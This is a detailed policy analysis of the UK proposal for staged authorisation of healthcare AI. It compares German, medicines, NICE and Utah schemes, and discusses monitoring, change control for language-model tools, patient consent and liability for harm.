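Confirmed diagnoses are the most reliable evidence of a tool's accuracy, but also the slowest to arrive. With 30 cancers a month, a tool with 95% sensitivity will miss one or two on average. An alarm set to go off at five or more misses in a month would sound by mistake about once in five years. If sensitivity fell to 85%, the alarm would have about a 48% chance of sounding in any given month, so the hospitals would probably catch the decline within two or three months, once they knew the diagnoses. A smaller decline, to 92%, could go on for years. Pooling results across hospitals would make a decline quicker to detect,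 but only if the cause affected all of them, since a faulty scanner at one site would barely change the total.

Clinicians' ratings are also easy to collect. Clinicians gave a thumbs up or thumbs down to about one in eight of AI Consult's responses. About 13% of those ratings were negative in the first two weeks, when Penda was still rewriting the model's instructions, and between 4% and 7% were negative in later weeks. A sudden return to 13% would have been worth investigating.

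### Why supervised results may not last

Results from the provisional stage reflect the performance of the tool and its supervisors together. If the invented tool's 3,000 cases involved no serious harm, that would be partly because the radiologists caught its errors. Suppose they caught nine in ten of the dangerous ones. An upper limit of 0.1% on harm would then be compatible with dangerous errors in up to 1% of cases, and without the radiologists, all of those errors would reach patients.

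Hospitals should record the tool's original answer separately from the final decision. They can use the final decisions to judge how well the supervision works, but they need the original answers to work out how often the tool itself is wrong.

Close attention can also make a tool look more useful than it will be later. In the first month of the 2025 study, the clinicians with alerts made only 4% fewer treatment errors, which could have been chance. Penda then sent managers and enthusiastic colleagues to coach them, and told each clinician how their responses to red alerts compared with their peers'. The reduction rose to 13%. At first, the clinicians with alerts left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same share as in the group that could not see the alerts. With coaching, this fell to 20%. Korom and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the coaching and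 feedback, although Penda also fixed technical faults in the first month.

A hospital that bought the tool later and skipped the coaching might therefore get results closer to those of the first month. The randomised trial is some evidence against this, because Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool and the notes still improved. But some of the clinicians had presumably had the earlier coaching, and all of them still worked for Penda.

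Some faults appear only when many people use a tool at once. Penda's team tested AI Consult extensively before launch. But when clinicians across all the clinics began using it, the answers slowed so much that they often came too late to help, and Penda had to rewrite part of the code. Five carefully chosen hospitals might never put enough load on a system to reveal such a fault.

The bias can also work against the tool. Radiologists who know that researchers are watching may be unusually careful when they work without the software, which leaves it less room to improve their results.

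The surest way to learn how a tool performs with less supervision is to reduce supervision gradually and keep measuring. For example, two of five hospitals could stop asking radiologists to record an opinion before they see the tool's answer, while the other three continued to ask. If the two hospitals began to miss more cancers, automation bias would be a likely explanation, and they could bring the safeguard back. To detect such an increase, they would need to keep enough independent checks in place, such as having a second radiologist reread a random sample of images without seeing the tool's answers.

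## How a system could gain full authorisation, or lose its place

According to the MHRA's press release, fuller authorisation would depend on safety and performance in real use. Neither the press release nor HTN's summary of the report gives a pass mark, time limit or minimum number of patients. They also don't specify whether the MHRA would judge each product itself or leave that to approved bodies.

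The MHRA's statement on the government's response, reproduced in Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), is no more specific. Germany's scheme for health apps, Britain's conditional licences for medicines, NICE's early-use recommendations and a pilot in Utah have all had to specify the details it leaves out.

### What a scheme has to decide

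A provisional stage can end on a fixed date or after a fixed number of cases. A date is easy to enforce, but it can arrive before there is much evidence. In a year, a hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would run the X-ray reader on 36,500 images, while a tool for a rare childhood disease might be used on only 12 patients. A fixed number of cases guarantees some evidence, but a company content with its provisional sales can take as long as it likes to reach it. It seems best to use both, so that a company must reach a set number of cases to pass and loses its permission if it hasn't done so by a set date.

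The pass mark could be the accuracy the company promised, the results of ordinary care without the tool, or the record of similar products. With any of these, chance strongly affects the result when there are few cases. Suppose the X-ray reader has to find 90% of cancers. If the hospitals see only 30 cancers, a reader that really finds 85% would pass about 32% of the time, and one that really finds 92% would fail about 22% of the time. With 290 cancers, the 85% reader's chance of passing falls to about 1%.

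Someone then has to decide whether the system gains full authorisation. The manufacturer wants it to, and a hospital that has spent a year getting used to the software may want the same. An approved body is more detached, but the manufacturer chooses it and pays its fees. The MHRA has the least at stake in any one product, but it is under pressure to speed up access.

More steps mean more of these decisions. If each decision takes three months, a scheme with five steps adds 15 months to the time the company needs to collect its evidence. Another step is worth the extra three months if it introduces a new kind of risk, such as the first use at night without a radiologist in the building. It is harder to justify if it only raises the number of similar hospitals from 10 to 20.

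The scheme also needs a rule for late or inconclusive evidence. The company may ask for another six months because two hospitals started late, or the results may be a little worse than promised, which could be due to chance. Problems like these are much more likely than results showing that the reader is dangerous, in which case everyone will agree to stop.

### Germany: a year, and at most one more

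Since 2020, German doctors have been able to prescribe certain health apps, which statutory health insurers pay for. An app must already be legally on the market as a medical device and be listed in a directory kept by the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM). The German scheme therefore governs who pays for an app, whereas staged authorisation would govern whether anyone may use it.

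A company that can already prove its app's benefit gets a permanent listing. If it can't, it may apply for a trial listing of up to 12 months under section 139e of Book V of the Social Code. To apply, the company needs early data that make a benefit plausible and a study plan from an independent institution. The benefit can be medical, such as fewer days with migraine, or an improvement in how patients manage their care. The company normally proves the benefit by comparing people who use the app with people who don't.

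BfArM has three months to decide once it has the results. If the results fall short but suggest that later proof is more likely than not, it can extend the trial by up to 12 months. Otherwise it must remove the app. The company can then reapply only after a year and with new evidence, and it cannot have a second trial listing.

According to the national association of statutory health insurers, 68 apps had entered the directory by the end of 2024. Only about one in five had proved a benefit when they entered. By the end of 2024, about 40 had a permanent listing and about ten had left, some because their makers withdrew them. Of the apps whose trials had ended, roughly a quarter did not get a permanent listing. One of these was M-sense, a migraine app that entered in December 2020 and left in 2022 after failing to prove its benefit.

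Insurers object that they pay for unproven apps in the meantime. The company sets its own price for the first year, within limits, and the prices insurers later negotiate have averaged less than half that. The negotiated price applies from the thirteenth month even if the trial is still running, so a company gains little by prolonging the trial. A British scheme could copy this by letting companies charge the NHS full price only after full authorisation.

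Germany has been more cautious with riskier products. When it opened the directory to Class IIb devices in 2024, it did not let them use the trial listing, so their makers have to prove a medical benefit before listing. The Commission's proposal could well do the reverse, since an agent that prescribes drugs is the sort of novel system that would start in the provisional stage. The German approach makes sense for an app that a patient uses alone at home, but a hospital can supervise a risky system much more closely.

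### Medicines: a licence renewed every year

The MHRA already authorises some drugs provisionally. A conditional marketing authorisation lets a company sell a medicine for a serious condition before the clinical data are complete. The medicine must address an unmet need, its benefits must appear to outweigh its risks, and the company must be likely to supply the missing data soon. In November 2023, the MHRA gave this kind of authorisation to Casgevy, which treats sickle cell disease and beta thalassaemia by editing patients' genes. No regulator had approved a gene-editing treatment before.

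The authorisation lasts one year and the MHRA can renew it annually. Unlike the German scheme, it has no limit on the number of renewals. It comes with obligations, usually to finish particular trials by set dates, and a company that meets them can get a full authorisation.

Britain has run its own version only since 2021 and took its criteria from the EU, so the EU's longer record is more informative. The European Medicines Agency reviewed the first ten years of the EU scheme. By mid-2016, 30 medicines had received conditional authorisation. Eleven of them had moved to full authorisation, after about four years on average. Companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons, and 17 were still conditional. The EU had not revoked any. Some of the 17 were recent, so they were not necessarily stuck, but a licence that nominally lasts a year has evidently tended to last several.

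### NICE: three years for DERM

NICE's early-use recommendations apply to products that already have their UKCA or CE mark, and concern whether the NHS should use them while evidence is incomplete. In May 2025, NICE recommended DERM, skin-lesion software from the British company Skin Analytics, for three years of use. DERM examines magnified photographs from people whose GPs have referred them urgently for suspected cancer. NICE thought it was about as accurate as a dermatologist working from photographs, and that it could roughly halve the number of these patients who need to see a dermatologist. NICE wanted more evidence, including on people with black or brown skin. It recommended Moleanalyzer pro, another AI for the same job, only for use in research.

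Skin Analytics must confirm each year that it is collecting the evidence as planned, and NICE can change or withdraw its recommendation if the company does not. After three years the company submits its results, and NICE decides whether the NHS should use DERM routinely. That decision is due in 2028, so DERM is about halfway through.

Three years is long enough to find out what happened to most patients whom the AI cleared, which matters a great deal for a cancer test. The software could also change several times in that period. The yearly check helps with this, but it mainly confirms that the study is on course. If DERM missed a patient's melanoma in the first month, the patient would want the hospital to act on it well before the end of the year.

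A NICE recommendation is also weaker than an authorisation. If NICE decided against DERM in 2028, NHS trusts would have good reason to stop buying it, but DERM would keep its mark and private clinics could still use it.

### Utah: 250 renewals per class of drug

In January 2026, Utah announced an agreement with Doctronic, an American company whose AI can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, excluding controlled substances such as opioids. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, the AI can renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor approving each renewal. The agreement is with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily relax state rules for a company testing a product.

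Of the four schemes, Utah's is closest to the L-plate idea, because supervision falls as the system builds up a record. It also requires separate evidence for each class of drug, so success with blood pressure tablets doesn't free the AI to renew antidepressants.

But 250 renewals is a small sample. Even if the doctors found no serious errors in a class, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. Most of the 250 may also be for one or two popular drugs, so the AI could begin to act alone on another drug in the class that it has renewed only twice. Reaching 250 is also not enough to pass, because somebody still has to decide how many disagreements with the doctors are acceptable and how serious they can be.

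The evidence Doctronic gave the state beforehand was a comparison of 500 urgent-care cases, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the doctors' plan 99.2% of the time. That is impressive, but choosing a treatment for a new complaint is a different task from noticing that a patient should stop taking a drug they have been on for six years. The agreement's reviews test the second task directly, so they should be much more useful to a British regulator than the urgent-care figure.

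### Does provisional permission ever end?

Critics of provisional schemes expect temporary permission to become permanent, because it is hard to take a tool away from people who use it. Once a hospital relies on the X-ray reader, switching it off would make patients wait longer. The regulator would have to weigh a definite delay for thousands of people against a suspicion that the software misses slightly too many tumours, and it might easily keep the software in use while it waits for one more set of results.

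NICE has faced a mild version of this choice. In 2023 it assessed AI for reading chest X-rays of people whose GPs suspected lung cancer, and found too little evidence to recommend it outside research. But it allowed hospitals that already had the software to keep using it if they evaluated it properly and a clinician also reviewed the images. That was a reasonable compromise, but it meant a hospital's position depended partly on whether it had bought the software before anyone had shown that it worked.

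The German record counts against the critics, because apps do leave the directory and the law gives BfArM little discretion to let a failed trial continue. However, an app is unusually easy to withdraw, since clinics have not reorganised their staff around something like a migraine app. A typical prescription lasts 90 days, so patients can finish their course and doctors can stop prescribing it.

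The record for medicines is mixed. Lartruvo, a drug for soft tissue sarcoma, received conditional authorisation from the EU in 2016. In January 2019 a large trial found that it did not help patients live longer, and the EU revoked the authorisation that July. Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, received conditional authorisation in 2014. Later trials did not confirm its benefit, but the authorisation lasted nearly 11 years, until the EU refused to renew it in March 2025.

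The two cases differ in how clear the evidence was and in what patients stood to lose. Doctors had given Lartruvo with an older chemotherapy drug, which they could go on using alone. Boys with Duchenne who took Translarna had few other options, and their families fought to keep it. If this explains much of the difference, hospital AI becomes harder to withdraw over time. In its first months, withdrawing the X-ray reader would be like withdrawing Lartruvo, because the radiologists can still do the work without it. Once the hospital has lost those radiologists, it would be more like withdrawing Translarna.

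Companies can also challenge the loss of an authorisation. In August 2024 the European Commission revoked the conditional authorisation of Ocaliva, a liver drug, more than seven years after granting it. The company went to court, and the court temporarily suspended the revocation. Members of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare wanted disputes settled quickly to protect early access, but the Ocaliva case suggests that quick settlement matters just as much for ending access.

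### Expiry dates, fines and stronger enforcement

Automatic expiry is the most direct answer to the critics. Permission would end on a set date unless the regulator extended it, so delay would hurt the company, and nobody at the MHRA would have to take the unpopular step of withdrawing a tool. But permission under the medicines scheme also expires, and Translarna's was renewed about ten times. An expiry date therefore also needs a limit on renewals, and Germany's single extension is a good model.

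Under strict expiry, a good product could lapse because the MHRA was slow to review the results, and every hospital using it would have to switch it off at once. The rules could require the company to submit its evidence several months before the expiry date, as long as they also set the MHRA a deadline for its decision. If the evidence is late, the MHRA could stop new hospitals from joining and make existing ones return to full human checks. This would protect patients without an abrupt stop and give the company a strong reason to hurry, since its sales could not grow.

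None of this will work if hospitals can't manage without the software. The provisional stage could require each hospital to switch it off regularly, for example for one day a month, and show that its staff can handle the workload. This would make the software less profitable for a while, but it would show early on whether the software could realistically be withdrawn later.

HTN reports that the Commission wants tougher enforcement, including financial penalties for manufacturers that break the law. Fines suit companies that hide bad results, miss reporting deadlines or sell to hospitals outside the agreed list, but they have to be large enough to deter them. If the X-ray reader earns £200,000 a month, a £50,000 fine for handing in the evidence three months late is small compared with the £600,000 earned in that time.

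But fines don't suit the case that worries critics most, in which a company obeys every rule and its product is disappointing. Punishing a company for an honest trial with a poor result would be unfair, and the threat of punishment would make other companies less honest. In such cases, the regulator needs the power to end or narrow permission without having to prove that anyone did wrong. Narrowing is often enough. If the AI reader works well on images from fixed scanners and badly on those from portable machines, the MHRA could withdraw permission for the portable machines alone.

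Hospitals could also lose their place. If four hospitals supervise the reader properly but a fifth stops recording disagreements, removing the fifth would protect its patients and the quality of the evidence, and the other four could continue.

### Changes after full authorisation

Full authorisation would apply to a particular version of a product, which the company will soon want to replace. The main tool for authorising such changes in advance is the predetermined change control plan. Templeman-Coleman, a delivery manager at NHS England, credits the idea to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

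Suppose the maker of the X-ray reader expects to retrain it every six months. The maker first defines the changes that the plan covers. These might be retraining on new images of adults from listed makes of scanner, with the reader's purpose and form of output unchanged. Switching to a new type of image or adding children would fall outside the plan.

Next, the company describes how it will make and test each change. It might promise to test every new version on the same 2,000 old X-rays, and to release a version only if it finds at least as many cancers as the authorised one without many more false alarms. It might also promise to start each release at two hospitals. The plan should also explain how the company will restore the old version if something goes wrong.

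The company then assesses the possible benefits and harms of the changes. For example, a version that finds more small tumours may also lead to more healthy people having CT scans. The regulator or approved body reviews all this together with the product. The company can then release any version that falls within the plan and passes the tests, without asking again. If a version fails, the old one stays in use. Any change outside the plan requires a new submission.

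Under a plan of this kind, the regulator judges the tests that every change must pass, rather than each change. This saves a lot of time if the tests are good, but if they are poor, a single mistake in the plan will let through a series of bad updates.

The Commission's members asked about several of these difficulties in March, including feedback loops, requirements to call products back, and whether a plan could cover a category of technology instead of a single product. A shared plan for all chest X-ray readers would be cheaper for small companies and would let hospitals compare products on the same test. But companies might tune their software to that test, so somebody would have to keep replacing the test images.

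British rules on these plans are not yet final. The MHRA's draft device regulations include requirements for them, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. The MHRA has also promised draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI-enabled devices, as reported in Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026).

### NHS England's test with a language model

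MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* lists change control plans among three problems that the sandbox's pilot had identified as critical and unresolved. NHS England was one of the seven participants in that phase, and its Federated Data Platform team used a tool that summarises text with a large language model. Such tools are hard to cover with a change control plan because another company usually controls the underlying model.

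Templeman-Coleman describes the exercise, in which the team used synthetic data in a testing environment, so no patient's care or records were involved. The team asked what a plan for such a tool could cover. Possibilities included changing the prompts, which are the written instructions the tool gives the language model, and replacing the model with a newer one, such as moving from Claude 3.7 to 4.6.

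The team also intended post-market surveillance to trigger a planned change when the tool's performance slipped, and to show afterwards whether the change had worked. In a hypothetical example, a hospital might find that the share of summaries with an important omission had risen from 1% to 2%. That would trigger a planned revision of the prompts, and the hospital would keep counting omissions to see whether the share fell back to 1%.

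After working through a series of scenarios, the team concluded that plans and surveillance can together manage changes effectively. Companies could use them for foreseeable maintenance, such as correcting a model whose performance has declined. The conclusion holds only if the plan has sound methods for comparing the tool before and after a change, the surveillance data that prompts the change is trustworthy, and the tool stays within its intended use.

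Those conditions are hard to meet. There is no single right way to write a summary, so two doctors may disagree about whether an omission matters, and an apparent rise from 1% to 2% could come from a stricter reviewer. The exercise also couldn't show how doctors react to a changed tool, because no doctor was relying on it for a real patient. The exercise is decent evidence that somebody can write a workable plan for a language-model tool, but it would take real use to show how well such a plan protects patients.

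### Which changes should mean new L plates?

As with deciding which products count as new, the best test of whether a changed system should return to the provisional stage is probably whether the existing evidence still predicts its performance. Fixing a misspelt label doesn't call for a return. Neither does routine retraining within a good plan, if the new version passes its tests and the company monitors it closely for the first few weeks.

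Replacing the language model inside a tool is harder to classify. A new model may be better on average but make different mistakes, and staff will have learned to look for the old ones. For example, the old model might have left an important detail out of 20 summaries in 1,000, nearly always a drug allergy, so doctors learned to check allergies. The new model might leave details out of only 15, but these omissions are spread across doses, dates and family history. If doctors caught 18 of the original 20 omissions but only five of the new 15, the number they missed would rise from two to ten, even though tests on stored data would show an improvement.

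For that reason, a complete change of model should probably mean at least a short return to supervised use, even if the plan allows the change. This need not interrupt care, because a few hospitals could use the new version under supervision while the rest kept the old one, and the product would keep its authorisation throughout. This would not work if the developer of the underlying model switched off the old version. Before building a product on another company's model, manufacturers could guard against this by getting the developer to promise several months' notice of any shutdown.

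The case for going back is clearest when a change gives the AI a new purpose, a new group of patients or more independence. If radiologists have checked every answer from the X-ray reader, its record is weak evidence of how well it would do if it sent patients home by itself. The NHS lists new functions, adaptive learning and data updates among the changes the AI Airlock has been examining to work out what counts as significant.

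Small declines can also add up. Suppose a plan lets the share of cancers found drop by up to one percentage point with each new version, to allow for chance. After five updates, an AI reader that started at 95% could be down to 90% without failing a test. The plan should therefore compare each new version with the one that was given full authorisation, as well as with the previous version.

A product's use can change while its software stays the same. An MHRA workshop that included TORTUS, which makes an AI scribe, looked at ways to control use outside a product's stated purpose. If a hospital starts running the X-ray reader on children, the company may have done nothing wrong and may not even know. Sending the product back to the provisional stage everywhere would punish the company for the hospital's decision. It would be better to stop that hospital from using it on children, and to have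 the software check the patient's age before it gives an answer.

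## What patients would be told, and who answers for harm

Patients treated during the provisional stage would face risks that later patients mostly avoid, because some faults are discovered only after they have hurt somebody. A hospital could tell these patients only that it uses AI, or it could go further by telling them that the system is provisional, letting them refuse it, or asking for their formal consent to take part in research. The Commission's recommendations, as the MHRA and HTN summarise them, cover telling patients about AI but include little about the other options.

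### What patients would hear

The MHRA press release mentions a "new expectation to be informed" and a proportionate approach to keeping patients informed as the NHS adopts more AI. An expectation sounds weaker than a legal right. "Proportionate" presumably means that a poster in the waiting room is enough for software that books appointments, while a doctor should tell the patient about software that reads their brain scan. According to HTN, the Commission wants a "system approach" to transparency about AI in care, so NHS bodies and hospitals will probably decide what patients are told and when.

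Neither summary mentions telling patients that a system is provisional, although this would tell them much more about the risk. A patient who hears only "We use software to help read your scan" can't know whether the product is new or has ten years of good results. The hospital could instead say, "This software is new, five hospitals are trying it, and a radiologist checks every answer."

The law on consent may already require the longer version in some cases. In its 2015 *Montgomery* judgment, the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about a treatment's material risks and any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant. An agent that chooses a patient's drugs seems to fit this test fairly well. The X-ray reader fits less well, because it isn't a treatment and a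 radiologist also looks at the image.

Hospitals would also have to explain the word "provisional", which could alarm patients on its own. RAi UK's *How much do I need to know about AI in the NHS?* (2026) describes a roundtable at which one person wanted enough information to avoid "filling the gaps with fear, confusion, or the worst headline", but not a technical education. For the X-ray reader, that might mean telling patients what the software does, who checks it and whom to ask about it.

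The Commission recommended that the public be able to search for safety information about a specific AI-enabled device, including adverse incidents. The model for this search is the MHRA's interactive Drug Analysis Profiles, which show the suspected side effects that people have reported for each medicine.

Raw counts of incidents would mislead for provisional products. If a new X-ray reader has three reports from 10,000 uses and an older one has 60 from two million, the older product has 20 times as many reports but a tenth of the rate per use. A useful entry would give the number of uses next to the number of reports, and would show whether the product is still provisional and what limits apply to it.

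Patients also need a way to report problems themselves. HSSIB, England's patient safety investigator, called for "easy routes to raise concerns" in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). Patients can report problems with AI software only if the hospital has told them about it.

### Could a patient refuse?

An adult who is able to decide can refuse any treatment, but this doesn't clearly include a right to choose the tools clinicians use to provide it. Data protection law gives people a right to human intervention when a significant decision about them is fully automated. That right doesn't apply if a radiologist genuinely reviews the image, but the patient would have a better argument that it does if the radiologist approves every AI answer without looking.

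If a radiologist still reads every X-ray, a hospital could easily let patients refuse AI, because staff could just leave the software out. Refusal is much harder to accommodate when a tool sorts scans by urgency. The hospital would have to decide where in the queue to put a patient the software hasn't ranked, and that patient might wait longer as a result. Patients who refuse an agent that renews prescriptions would need a GP instead, so the usefulness of a right to refuse would depend on how soon they could get an appointment.

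Refusals would also weaken the evidence. In the earlier example, 150 patients from a minority group came to no serious harm, which put the upper limit on the group's rate of serious harm at 2%. If 40% of the group refused, only 90 would remain and the limit would rise to 3.3%. Refusals would probably be uneven, since women, people aged 16 to 24 and people with low or insecure incomes were less supportive of healthcare AI in the Health Foundation's surveys. These problems don't justify denying people a choice, but the regulator would need to know who had refused.

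### When supervised use becomes research

Matt Westmore, chief executive of the Health Research Authority (HRA), says the boundaries between research, innovation and care are "increasingly blurred", and the HRA asked the Commission for more clarity about them. Whether supervised use counts as research matters to patients because a study normally needs approval from an independent ethics committee, an information sheet and each participant's consent, while a hospital evaluating its own service usually needs none of these.

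Under the HRA's online test, any of three features suggests that a project is research: it assigns people to groups at random, it changes their care from accepted standards, or its findings are meant to apply elsewhere. Taken literally, the third would make the whole provisional stage research, since the X-ray reader would be tried in five hospitals to learn whether it is safe in others. But manufacturers also use post-market surveillance to learn things that apply elsewhere, and nobody asks patients to consent to that as research.

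The test would encourage hospitals to gather weaker evidence. A randomised trial of the software would clearly count as research, while a before-and-after study might be classed as an evaluation, which requires less paperwork. Yet the before-and-after study exposes patients to at least as much risk and produces less trustworthy results. A short approval process for low-risk comparisons would remove much of the incentive to choose the weaker design.

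Consent is hardest to get in emergencies. Someone having a stroke may be unable to speak or follow an explanation. In England and Wales, researchers can include people who can't consent if an ethics committee has approved the study, and must normally consult somebody who knows the patient. In an emergency they can start without that consultation, under certain conditions. If the provisional stage counted as ordinary care, these protections wouldn't apply, and the doctor would only have to act in the patient's best interests.

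The Commission left much of this to the HRA and, in its report, recognised the HRA's role in explaining the requirements. The HRA's two-year plan includes clearer guidance on when the rules for research apply.

### What the public was asked

The most detailed evidence on public opinion comes from three workshops that Ipsos ran for the Health Foundation in March and April 2026, some of them online. The 78 participants, from Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York, broadly reflected the UK population. They heard from experts, discussed real uses of AI and debated what regulators should prioritise. *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) combines the results with the Health Foundation's annual polling.

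The press release lists four of the five principles for regulation that the research produced: accuracy is the public's top priority, human oversight is critical, rules should be proportionate to risk, and AI should not lead to worse care for any group. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* adds that participants wanted continuous monitoring, clear accountability and a regulator able to step in.

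According to Ipsos, participants generally expected an AI tool to match or beat the clinician who does the same job, "given enough time in a real-world setting". They valued speed, but only once accuracy and oversight were assured. A model in the provisional stage meets the condition on oversight, but its accuracy in ordinary care is still unproven. Participants might have accepted that for a limited period, or they might have objected that accuracy should come first.

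Ipsos' summary of the research and the short accounts by the MHRA and the Health Foundation don't mention any question about early or staged use. At a techUK roundtable in February 2026, however, eight organisations, mostly healthcare AI companies, discussed phased authorisation as something that would help.

The polls cover many more people but in less depth. In December 2025, Ipsos surveyed 2,214 UK adults from a panel it recruits at randomly chosen addresses. Support was highest for administrative uses and lowest for AI that decides who gets seen first. Support for every use fell when people were asked about AI without human oversight. Many respondents thought AI should be at least as safe as the best professionals, and a minority thought it would never be safe enough. In the Health Foundation's 2025 survey of about 8,000 people, 38% expected AI to improve the quality of care and 19% expected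 it to make care worse, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Public back new NHS App functions, but many remain cautious about AI*.

In March 2026 National Voices, a coalition of health charities, held three online workshops with people whom such surveys can miss: 11 young people, nine unpaid carers and six people with a learning disability. They asked for plain-language information, a person to talk to and the ability to opt out. They cared more about who is accountable for harm than about how the technology works. The group was tiny, but its requests are more specific than anything in the polls, and hospitals could meet most of them during a provisional stage.

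### A missed stroke

Suppose a provisional tool looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. A 60-year-old arrives at a hospital in England with slurred speech and a weak arm. The tool finds no blockage, the supervising doctor looks at the scan and agrees, and the patient goes home. By the next morning the patient can't walk. Another doctor then finds the blockage on the original scan.

The hospital has a legal duty of candour, so it must tell the patient about an incident this serious and apologise. An honest account would mention the software. The patient could sue the doctor, the hospital or the manufacturer, but not the tool, because AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, as Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* points out.

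The patient would sue for negligence over **the doctor's mistake**. They would have to show that no responsible body of doctors would have read the scan that way, or that there was no logical basis for doing so. The claim would fail if the blockage was so faint that a competent doctor might have missed it. If it was obvious, agreeing with the software is unlikely to be much of a defence.

The patient also has to show that the mistake probably caused the disability. A patient who would have had a 60% chance of avoiding it with prompt treatment can recover full compensation, but one who would have had a 40% chance will usually get nothing.

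In practice the claim would be against the hospital, because an NHS trust is legally responsible for the negligence of its employees and a state scheme pays. The hospital may also have been negligent itself. For example, the company might have warned that the tool was weak on small arteries at the back of the brain and nobody told the doctors, or the hospital might have given one doctor far too many scans to check. Claims like these may be easier to prove than the one about the doctor's judgement, since emails and rotas are easier to interpret than a faint shadow on a scan.

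**The manufacturer** is harder to hold liable. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that its maker was careless. But Marks & Clerk's *Doctors, bots and the buck* notes that software has been held not to be a "product" under the Act. The result could be rather arbitrary. If a model were built into a scanner, the patient could argue that the scanner was the defective product, but that argument would be much weaker if the hospital used the same model over the internet.

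Without the Act, the patient has to prove that the company was negligent in designing or testing the tool, or in warning people about its weaknesses. To do this, the patient has to get technical records and pay experts to interpret them. The company will point out that it told the hospital to have a doctor check every answer.

The provisional label could increase the doctor's exposure to liability and reduce the company's. A doctor acts more reasonably in relying on a tool with years of good results than on one that, under its own rules, nobody should trust yet. Even if the 1987 Act applied, the company could argue that people are entitled to expect less safety from an openly provisional product. The Act defines a defect by the safety that people are generally entitled to expect, taking warnings into account. The company could also use the Act's defence for defects that nobody could have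 discovered with the knowledge available at the time.

Quite possibly nobody would be liable. The tool was wrong and the patient can't walk, but the doctor's reading was defensible, the hospital followed the rules and the company tested carefully. The patient might be better off in a clinical investigation, because companies that sponsor such studies commonly agree to compensate injured participants without proof of fault.

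### What the Commission would change

The Commission proposed a "shared-responsibility model", in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals, regulators and others each have distinct responsibilities. This should make it easier to identify who failed to do what. If the model makes the manufacturer responsible for warning hospitals about an AI tool's weaknesses, and the hospital responsible for passing the warnings on, a harmed patient's lawyers can check whether each did so.

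The Commission's proposed contracts would mainly affect who ends up paying. If the trust compensates the patient, it can ask a court to make the company contribute, but only if the company was also liable to the patient. An indemnity in the contract would avoid that problem, because the company would have promised to pay. In *Accelerating AI in the NHS*, the law firm Capsticks already advises healthcare providers to define liability in their agreements with suppliers. Neither kind of clause helps a patient who can't win a claim against the trust.

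The Commission wants the Department of Health and Social Care to bring together healthcare organisations from across the UK. According to HTN, these organisations should ensure that patients have access to redress if their care "falls below what is reasonably expected". That wording seems to cover a patient whose doctor missed an obvious blockage, but it is less clear whether it applies when the doctor acted reasonably and the software didn't work. The government has accepted the recommendation, but a promise to bring organisations together doesn't by itself give anyone a right to compensation.

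Medical Protection, which has an interest in the issue because it defends doctors against claims, welcomed much of the report but was disappointed that it made no specific recommendation on updating product liability law. In its policy paper, *Closing the AI liability gap*, it argues for protecting the NHS and clinicians from the cost of claims when a defective AI product causes harm. The Law Commission is reviewing how product liability applies to digital products.

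### Would supervising doctors take the blame?

Medical Protection says that a doctor could face an allegation of negligence either for rejecting a correct answer from the AI or for following a wrong one. The doctor could then become a "liability sink", the person who takes the blame for a system they don't control. The Commission recognised this risk and, according to Medical Protection, observed that professionals should not be accountable for risks they can't realistically manage.

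Staged authorisation could make the problem worse, because the doctor's check is the reason for allowing an unproven tool to be used with patients. Whenever the tool fails, somebody can say the doctor should have caught the error, although clinicians often miss AI errors even after training. Lawyers, doctors' defence organisations and NHS bodies at a roundtable in March 2026 thought liability already tends to fall on professionals in practice. Even the companies at the techUK roundtable worried about liability sinks, though they preferred clearer guidance to new legislation.

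Manufacturers, including the company behind the stroke tool, would keep their legal duties throughout staging, such as surveillance, and the Commission wants those that neglect them to be fined. This gives defenders of staging a good answer to the worry that supervision would let companies stop caring about safety. But the MHRA enforces most of these duties, and a fine doesn't compensate the patient or clear the doctor of blame.

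The financial part of the doctors' complaint is weaker in the NHS, where the state normally pays damages. Doctors in private practice need their own cover and are more exposed. Whoever pays, all of them could still face years of litigation or a General Medical Council investigation, which can end a career.

The fairest solution for patients is probably to make no-fault compensation a condition of provisional permission, as in many company-sponsored studies. If the stroke tool were used on 10,000 patients and two suffered avoidable disabilities costing £500,000 each, the company would owe £1 million, or £100 per patient. Many small companies couldn't afford that, so the government might have to share the cost. That could be justified because later patients benefit from what the early ones went through.

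Doctors would be better protected if the hospital wrote down what they were supposed to check. A doctor who looks at the same scan as the tool can fairly be held responsible for missing a blockage that any colleague would have seen, but not for a fault in how the software processed the image. The hospital should also record the doctor's opinion before the tool gives its answer. The company can argue that its tool made no difference if the doctor had already written "no blockage". But if the doctor wrote "possible blockage" and then changed it, the tool's influence is plain, though the doctor will still have to explain the change.

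## What it would take to put the proposal into law

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, but this did not change device law. Ministers set out ten priority areas. On staged authorisation, they promised to explore pathways that would let the NHS use promising AI tools earlier, under close supervision, while more evidence comes in.

### Acceptance and deadlines

The press release, MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), gives no date, lead body or planned consultation for staged authorisation. Other promises in it do have dates. The draft guidance on changes to devices is due by December 2026, and a consultation on what counts as an AI-enabled device, and which risk class it belongs in, is due to begin in 2027. The government has also promised a roadmap by spring 2027 with timelines and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations,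 so the missing details for staged authorisation may appear then.

Anyone can check in January whether the MHRA has published its draft guidance. The promise to explore staged authorisation is much harder to break, because the government could explore the idea thoroughly and then drop it.

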